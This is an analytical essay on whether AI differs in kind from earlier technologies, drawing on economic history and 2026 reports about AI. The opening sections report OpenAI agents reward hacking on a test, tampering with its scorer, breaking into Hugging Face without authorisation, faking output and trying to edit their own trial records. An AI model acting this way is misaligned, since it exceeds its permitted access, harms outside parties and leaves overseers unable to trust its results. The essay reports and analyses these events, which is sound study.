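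The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automatic scorer would reject them. Hundreds of agents then worked together to fool or tamper with the scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores.

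The agents' written reasoning may not fully explain their actions, but it shows that they could state a limit and still cross it. One agent wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then described the risk and returned to its goal. Another paused over the same problem, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and itself suggested that the models might not have considered the work cheating. The reasoning, which OpenAI published a month later, makes Fortune's suggestion hard to believe.

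There is less evidence that the agents meant to deceive people. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that they faked some of the output in more than 7% of the transcripts he and his colleagues examined, but only in small tests that were easy to notice. The faked output was meant to mislead the scorer, and the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to obtain rewards, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that one OpenAI team had seen models reach the internet in late May, and that the company's training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. OpenAI had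 therefore accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour that led the agents to break the rules of the test.

The conditions were also unusual. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to break into computer systems can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. But there were other incidents. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model. The next month, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

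California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claim. The state also alleges that OpenAI noticed an agent's escape in September within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI replied that all large developers face such risks and that the suit singles out one. The difference between 80 and tens of thousands shows how much these totals depend on what people count as an incident, so they are poor evidence of how often agents do serious harm.

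Older weapons have also acted without orders. A sea mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship. In February 1904 the Russian minelayer *Yenisei* sank after hitting one of its own mines, and mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War went on killing Chinese fishermen and sailors. In 1907 governments agreed at The Hague that anchored mines should become harmless if they broke loose. But a mine can respond in only one way, and it can't try another approach when something blocks it.

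Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It entered service in the mid-1980s, and Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, it would allow a retaliatory launch. By most accounts, a few officers in a deep bunker would still have made the final decision. Even a fully automatic version would only have followed a rule set by its designers, and the danger was that the rule might be wrong for the circumstances.

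Engineered pathogens are a better counterexample because they reproduce and can evolve in ways their makers did not choose. In 1995 a virus that Australian scientists were testing on an island as a way to control rabbits escaped to the mainland and killed millions of rabbits. That virus was natural, but an engineered one could escape in the same way. Viruses, however, evolve through random changes, most of which fail, whereas the July agents described their obstacle in words, divided up the work and changed their plan within hours.

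Earlier software has also escaped its maker's control. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a program that spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. He had written every method it used to break in, whereas nobody at OpenAI had told the agents how to reach Hugging Face or asked them to go there.

The closest parallel may be a human workforce. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested, because managers had set sales targets that staff could not meet honestly. Like people, AI can find forbidden ways to hit a target, which earlier machines could not do. In this respect it differs in kind from other technologies, though it did not acquire the ability all at once. OpenAI recalls a program from about a decade ago that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect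 points instead of finishing the race.

### Helping to build its successor

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to see what happens inside AI companies. According to 胡 (2026), in *AI正自主制造下一代AI？* ("Is AI building the next generation of AI on its own?"), Anthropic divided its research into types of work and rated each on a six-level scale of automation that draws on work by the research group Epoch AI. By August Claude was "leading" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at least at the level of collaboration between people and AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

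The rise to 26% may have been less dramatic than it looks. A type of work counts as led by Claude only once it crosses the threshold between two levels, so many small improvements could have pushed a lot of work across at about the same time. Anthropic also used its own models as raters, and admitted that they might make the same mistakes as the models they were judging. No other company uses the same method, so outsiders can't compare the figure with a rival's.

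OpenAI measures how often its agents finish a research task without help. Between March and October 2026 the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI describes the results as uneven:

| Kind of work | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
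| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

Agents were much better at watching an experiment than at writing some of the software that research depends on. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents now complete 46% of short research tasks on their own") says that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which would affect the rates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity does not by itself mean faster scientific progress.

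OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers are weak evidence, but the staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate by that much. They were less impressed by the agents' ideas. Most credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its planned successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist said that an agent had suggested important ones. Another was confident that they still chose research ideas better than the models did, but not that this would last.

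The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's records and interviewing staff, and it assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster rather than how much work AI did. It estimated that since October 2025 their scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's tentative estimate that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. That would be about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace, so without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace.

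These numbers are less precise than they look. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 figure. Lorica's (2026) *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Readers can't check the 80% figure properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions, which a company's own report would not have done, but its conclusion still rests heavily on its judgement.

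Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but progress only roughly doubled. Either they overestimated the effect or most of the extra work did not lead to better models. METR (2026) had warned in May that a survey of this kind gave little evidence about risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

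Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for faster research, which is roughly two years of progress in one year, with AI plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). This is her own opinion, not METR's. The estimate of 1.9 has too wide a margin of error to show which of them is right.

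Even a large speed-up would not prove that the process can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI into AI research was not yet self-sustaining. As an invented example, suppose that doubling research effort improves AI's research ability by half a doubling. That adds half a doubling of effort, which brings a quarter of a doubling more, then an eighth, and so on. The later rounds together add only one further doubling, and then the process stops. If each doubling of effort instead improved AI's research ability by 1.2 doublings, every round would be larger than the last. Good's intelligence explosion requires something like this second case.

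METR's assessment, which came after Cunningham's paper, found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic over the next year. But Anthropic keeps adding chips and money, so its progress does not show what AI could sustain without those additions. METR also said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cunningham's finding is a reason to doubt that it will compound, at least with the AI of September 2026.

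Machine tools were an early example of a technology that helped to improve itself. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that cut very accurate screws. Engineers put accurate screws into new lathes, which could then cut better ones. People have used machine tools to make other machine tools ever since, and have chosen every improvement themselves.

Chip design is a closer comparison. A modern processor has billions of transistors, far more than anyone could arrange by hand, so engineers design it with programs that run on the previous generation of chips. This cycle has lasted for decades without becoming self-sustaining. Better computers have helped, but the problems have grown harder even faster. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than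 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

So far, AI's contribution to building its successor differs from that of chip-design software only in degree. AI covers a much wider range of work, and some researchers say it has begun to suggest ideas. It would differ in kind if it chose its own research directions and kept up the pace of progress without more people or money, but none of the companies' measurements show this yet.

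### Building without a theory

Developers can predict some things about a model before they train it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text by extrapolating from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computing. But developers cannot infer from a score for predicting text whether the model will be able to write a legal argument or find a weakness in a program. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly says that performance on established tests often improves predictably, but that bigger training runs also produce new abilities "in subtle and surprising ways". GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that meant very little. About four years later GPT-4, trained with at least 100,000 times as much effective computing, could answer sophisticated questions about science and law.

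The atomic bomb is an unusual case because its designers knew the principle before they built it. Building without that knowledge looks alarming by comparison, but even nuclear theory did not prevent the miscalculation at Castle Bravo. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine by 1712. More than a century later, in 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how such engines turn heat into work, and physicists corrected and completed it around 1850.

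In the meantime, engineers made great progress by measuring. From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall published monthly reports of how much water each engine raised for a given amount of coal. These reports worked much like today's AI benchmarks, since engineers could see which design performed best and copy it. The average engine became roughly three times as efficient over about the next thirty years. People also learned about the dangers from experience. Boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and in 1865 an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people on the Mississippi.

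Medicine still depends on trial and error. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody understood how it relieved pain until the British pharmacologist John Vane worked out the main mechanism in 1971. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, usually because they don't work well enough or turn out to be unsafe. In the late 1950s doctors began giving thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it left some 10,000 babies with severe birth defects. In response, governments required much stronger evidence before a drug could be sold, but not a complete theory of how it worked.

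The lack of theory is therefore a difference of degree, and regulators already know how to handle products that nobody fully understands. They require a drug to be tested on a few people, then on more, and they keep monitoring it after it goes on sale. Embedded evaluators and staged releases could serve a similar purpose for AI.

AI makes such testing harder. The makers of steam engines knew roughly what kinds of surprise to expect, such as explosions. A general-purpose model may turn out to be good at something unexpected, such as chemistry, and it can do so many things that nobody can list them all in advance, let alone test them. It may also behave differently under test. In July, some of OpenAI's agents tried to edit their own trial records, which a drug cannot do. That problem comes from AI's ability to act rather than from the lack of a theory, though a better theory might help solve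 it.

### Copying at little cost

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training it may cost billions of dollars, but anyone with the file can copy it for almost nothing. Running the copies costs more because each one needs chips, but that cost falls quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (fragments of words) when it released GPT-3.5 in late 2022. Less than three years later, users could process the same number with a better model for about four cents.

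Even with stolen atomic secrets, the Soviet Union had to build much of the expensive plant that the United States had built at Hanford to make plutonium. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. In between, it had to find uranium, build a reactor that started only in 1948, and extract the plutonium. Historians generally think the spying saved a year or two.

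Someone who stole a model's weights would avoid the cost of training, the most expensive part of building it. CBS News reports that Anthropic warned investors about theft by foreign governments and by insiders, including people who might use a false identity to get a job there. A thief would still need chips, and a data centre to run millions of copies. Without the methods and staff that produced the model, the thief might also struggle to build the next version, and the stolen copy would soon be out of date. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues nevertheless argue that espionage could make any country's lead in AI short-lived.

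The Soviet Union needed four years to turn stolen information into an atomic bomb, but other dangerous software has been copied and reused within weeks. In April 2017 an anonymous group published hacking tools that had apparently come from the US National Security Agency. Four weeks later an attacker used one of them to spread the WannaCry program, which disabled more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

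In this respect AI differs in kind from the bomb but not from ordinary software. Pathogens are even easier to copy, since they replicate themselves and need no chips. They also act without orders and change over generations, and nobody can fully predict their effects from theory. Pathogens are therefore the best counterexample to the claim that AI is the first technology to combine these properties. But they can't be used to solve most problems, and evolution favours variants that spread, whether or not they are useful to anyone.

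Copying a model provides more skilled work than copying earlier technologies did. Training a human engineer takes years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform, according to 胡, and it could start another in moments. Copies of a model also share its faults. If a company hired 700 people and they began breaking into another firm, one of them might well tell a manager. Most of OpenAI's July agents ran on the same model, and the company instead learned what they were doing from a security alert.

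## Could AI be an ordinary general-purpose technology?

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It is the best-known case against treating AI as unprecedented. Its argument rests on slow adoption. A company can start another copy of a model in moments, but it may need years to work out how to use it well. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI's effects will take decades to arrive and that people can keep control of it, as they have with other tools. They still put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

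### Why better models need not mean faster change

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which can require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. Narayanan illustrates the stages with software in a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models led to AI code editors, some individuals began making simple apps with them, and eventually people might expect software tailored to each user.

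Each stage has its own speed limit, so rapid invention does not guarantee rapid diffusion. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but over more than two decades, because a mistake on a road can kill someone. Hospitals have also had reason to be careful. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could pick out patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

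Counting users can hide how little they use a technology. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to a study the essay cites. Test scores can mislead in a similar way. GPT-4 reportedly outscored about 90% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam rewards remembering the law, and lawyers spend much of their time on work with no single right answer.

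### Ability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think we should measure power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People have gained power mainly through tools and knowledge, with almost no change in their biology, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool. They therefore think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI, and they expect people using AI to keep up in most work that matters.

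They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, and the second already looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that a donation test would not settle the matter, because people often give to charity willingly. That is a fair point, but the result makes it harder to believe that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion.

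If AI gains power only when people give it some, people can also limit how much they give. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists methods that engineers already use: giving a system access only to what it needs, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing cut-outs that stop it when something goes wrong. Engineers can use these methods without first aligning a superintelligence. The essay also predicts that more and more human work will consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

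The July attack on Hugging Face poses a problem for this part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the risks of AI arise from deploying it, not from developing it, but OpenAI's agents caused the damage during an internal test. They could answer that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and isolated the agents badly, which are ordinary engineering failures with ordinary remedies. They would at least have to explain why one of the richest and most experienced developers made those mistakes. A 2026 forum post, *AI is not normal technology*, also disputes their claim that control needs no technical breakthroughs.

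### What they have written since

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They reduced their thesis to the claim that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable model and its effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They added that neither a disappointing nor an impressive new model should change anyone's mind about this.

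Narayanan and Kapoor's new slogan was "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because about a year later it apparently had only 200 million. That criticism is weaker now, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

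More importantly, they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. They still did not expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because improving an AI system's design cannot remove obstacles outside it, such as the time a drug trial takes.

Two months later Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of their opponents, including Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. This narrows the dispute to whether such systems are close and whether barriers outside the laboratory would hold them back.

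### The forty years that electricity took

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Nearly forty years later, electricity had done little to raise measured productivity in American manufacturing. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), and most writers who compare AI with electricity now follow his account. The table combines figures from the American factory censuses with productivity estimates by the economist John Kendrick.

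| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors | Annual productivity growth in manufacturing over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | about 5% | under 1% |
| 1909 | about 25% | under 1% |
| 1919 | about 55% | over 5% |
| 1929 | about 80% | |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Builders stacked the floors to keep the shafts short, and managers put the machines that needed the most power nearest the shaft, even if that didn't suit the work. The whole system turned even when only a few machines were in use.

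The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly put one big motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. Buteau reports in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that they gained almost nothing from this substitution. The gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor. They could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

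That meant a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had good reason to wait until it wore out. Managers and workers also had to learn a new way of running a factory. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* stresses that these other investments, in layouts, skills and business models, had to come before the gains. David estimated that electrification accounted for about half of the jump in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

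Steam was also slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains in Britain came only after 1830 (IMF 2025), more than half a century after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to have much effect on average productivity.

Electricity is a good guide to AI only if companies have an equivalent of the shafts and belts that factories kept when they replaced steam engines with electric motors. Many probably do. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same approvals, meetings and job descriptions resembles those factories. But procedures are easier to change than buildings, and companies don't have to wait for them to wear out.

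### Does it matter who invents it first?

Narayanan and Kapoor credit the political scientist Jeffrey Ding with influencing their account of diffusion. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that a general-purpose technology brings its benefits over decades and across the whole economy, so the advantage goes to the country that spreads it most widely. He thinks this takes large numbers of competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. His argument contradicts the common view that a country rises by inventing the most important technology of its day and dominating the new industry.

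One of his cases is the United States between 1870 and 1914, when American industry became the most productive in the world, well ahead of both Germany and Britain. On the common view, Germany should have pulled ahead, because its chemical companies led the world in research and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But dyes were useful to only a few industries. American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across industries that made guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, although Maudslay and other British engineers had invented many of the original tools. The United States also trained mechanical engineers on a large scale, going from six engineering schools in 1862 to 126 by 1917.

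The United States also had a huge home market and plenty of coal, iron and land, so engineering schools can't explain all of its success. Ding's theory fits Japan better, which led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but spread computers through its economy more slowly than the United States.

If Ding is right about AI, a few months' lead in building the best model matters much less than American officials suggest, and China's plan to put AI into factories and hospitals may be a better strategy than racing to superintelligence. But his cases concern economic growth over decades, so they offer little guidance on a technology that could improve itself quickly enough to widen a short lead, or give its owner a decisive weapon before the rest of the economy adapts.

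### What the figures showed in 2026

The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or about six percentage points a year, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. The share of American factory power that came from electric motors rose by two or three points a year between 1899 and 1929, so AI appears to be spreading at least twice as fast. The comparison is biased in AI's favour, however, because a firm counts as a user if it uses AI for anything at all, whereas the factory censuses measured how much of the power came from motors.

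Large companies have moved faster, but with limited results so far. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

AI's effects should appear first in programming, and the results there resemble those in early electric factories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. The number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find users who want it. The gap may close as companies reorganise, as happened in factories, or writing code may never have been the main constraint on software.

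Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noted in May that average economic growth and unemployment below 5% also fit the view that AI is a normal technology. Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread job losses.

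The best evidence for the other side is AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion. Anthropic's was about the same. Few companies of that size have grown so fast, and businesses would be unlikely to keep paying for something they hardly used. Still, the two firms' combined revenue equals only about 0.4% of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Sales can grow very fast and still be too small to show up in national statistics for several years, as happened with steam.

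### Could AI do the work of adoption itself?

An AI agent might be able to redesign an office by reading a company's procedures, rewriting its old software and training the staff. If so, AI would shorten the slowest stage of its own diffusion, which is reorganising the workplace. No earlier general-purpose technology could do this. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, for example.

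*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, makes a related argument that people can fit AI into their work with almost no preparation, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, and often do so without asking their employer. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey from the same period, in which about 12% asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before. The gap must partly reflect differences in whom the surveys asked and what they counted as a clinical decision. Both figures are too old to show how doctors work in late 2026.

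The AI Futures Project also argues that the most aggressive users will determine how quickly AI matters, even if cautious users such as hospitals adopt it slowly. In its scenario, the aggressive users are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The laboratories are lightly regulated, good at using AI and able to try a new model at once, so most barriers to diffusion don't apply to them. *Lab vs. Life* identifies where progress happens as a basic difference between the two accounts. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on repeated trials in the outside world.

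This is a serious objection, and METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast gives it some support. Narayanan and Kapoor also say openly that they left military AI out of their essay because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. Their case for slow change therefore doesn't cover one of the three groups that their critics worry about most.

Outside the laboratories, people still seem to do most of the work of adopting AI. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which it would hardly need to do if its models could do this work. Even if they could, a hospital would still have to decide who is liable for a mistake, and a union or regulator could still refuse a change that makes sense in theory.

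### Faster growth has happened before

For most of the time since farming began, the world economy probably grew by less than 0.1% a year, so it took about 700 years or more to double. It now grows by roughly 3% a year and doubles in about 23 years. A forecast based on the first ten thousand years of farming would have badly underestimated growth over the next three hundred.

Tom Davidson asked whether this could happen again in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as 30% a year, at which the economy would double in under three years. His argument depends on a feedback loop:

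1. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again.
2. As countries became rich, families had fewer children, so higher output no longer produced many more people.
3. If AI could do what workers and researchers do, higher output would pay for more chips, which would run more AI workers and restore the loop.

Many AI researchers find something like this plausible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The respondents were experts on AI, though, and the question is largely about economics.

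Economists tend to worry about bottlenecks. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years for research and six for trials and approval. If AI cut the research time to zero, the drug would still take six years, so development would be only about 1.7 times as fast, however capable the AI became. The same kind of limit applies to a whole economy if some essential tasks stay slow.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, gives a cautious estimate of AI's economic effect. It predicts that companies will profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years, saving about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade, which would be hard to notice. The method is sensible, but the answer depends almost entirely on the 4.6%. If AI instead did half of all tasks at half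 the cost, the same multiplication would give 25%, or more than 2% a year on top of normal growth. Acemoglu was estimating the effect of the AI of the early 2020s, while people who expect explosive growth are describing systems that could do nearly everything.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also allows for a slowdown. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that shortages of power, chips and data will slow growth in the size of training runs, adjusted for better algorithms, from at least tenfold a year in recent years to about fivefold a year over the next decade.

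History only partly supports the case for explosive growth. Growth has sped up enormously before, so 3% a year is not a fixed limit. But earlier accelerations were slow. Britain's income per head grew by well under 1% a year during the early Industrial Revolution, and people living through it could easily have missed the change in average income. A jump to 30% within ten or twenty years would have no precedent, even if a jump of that size over several generations would have one.

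A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* thinks even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison, because machines took over physical work and left mental work to people. That difference would matter a great deal if AI took over nearly all mental work, since people would have no obvious work to move to. It matters less while they can still move to other mental work, such as from writing code to checking it.

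### When averages are no help

American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020, close to its lowest in fifty years, to 14.8% in April. The February figure was accurate, but it contained no information about the virus that was already spreading.

The AI Futures Project uses the Covid-19 pandemic to criticise Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ordinary risks and "speculative" ones, which might turn out to be zero. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" expected a disaster because infections were rising quickly. "Base-raters" noted that the world usually doesn't change very quickly, which is a good rule but did not hold at that time.

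One example can't show that growthers are usually right, and people forget the alarms that came to nothing. Still, the economic argument that AI is a normal technology is little reassurance against a sudden disaster, because a single group could use AI to make a dangerous pathogen even if the rest of the economy had not adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that catastrophes are possible and want governments to prepare by making society more resilient, for example by strengthening the defences an attacker would have to get past. That would help with many disasters, including some that have nothing to do with AI, but much less with one that leaves no time to recover.

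### Every generation's new age

David Edgerton, a British historian, argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that promises of a future transformed by technology are old and repetitive. When the first telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic in 1858, two American writers declared it "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist". The cable failed within weeks, and the American Civil War began less than three years later. In 1944 George Orwell complained of repeatedly reading that "the aeroplane and the radio have abolished distance", which people had been saying since before the First World War.

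If people call their technology unprecedented whether or not it is, their claim is almost no evidence that it is. The same goes for the feeling of living through something extraordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor first attributed that feeling to bias, then decided that it had a real cause. Earlier technologies reached people gradually as prices fell, whereas each new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and people have to decide immediately whether to use it.

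But the historians' caution doesn't prove that any particular claim is false. The first railway passengers did travel faster than any horse could carry them, and the people who thought in 1945 that the atomic bomb had changed war were right. Confident claims that nothing much will change have also been wrong. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", less than twelve years before an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

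### What would count for each side

Some observations over the next few years would help to separate the two views:

| What to watch | Would suggest an ordinary technology | Would suggest something new |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' use of AI | It rises by a few points a year, mostly for small tasks | Most firms hand over whole jobs within two or three years |
| Software | Code keeps growing much faster than finished products | Releases and downloads catch up without more staff |
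| US productivity growth | It stays near 2% a year, or reaches about 3% as in the computer boom of 1995–2004 | It stays above 5% for several years |
| AI research | Progress slows when the growth of chips and spending slows | Progress keeps accelerating anyway |
| Forecasting and persuasion | Trained people with simple tools keep up | AI clearly beats them, even at getting people to act against their own interests |
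| Control | Monitoring and limited access stop nearly all escapes | Agents keep escaping from companies that follow good practice |

The table omits high test scores because Narayanan and Kapoor expect them too. Productivity growth is the hardest evidence to dispute, but it would come last. Statisticians need several years to tell a lasting change from a temporary rise, and the *AI 2027* scenario would be over by then. Evidence from AI research and control would give an earlier warning, but it is less precise and much of it belongs to the companies.
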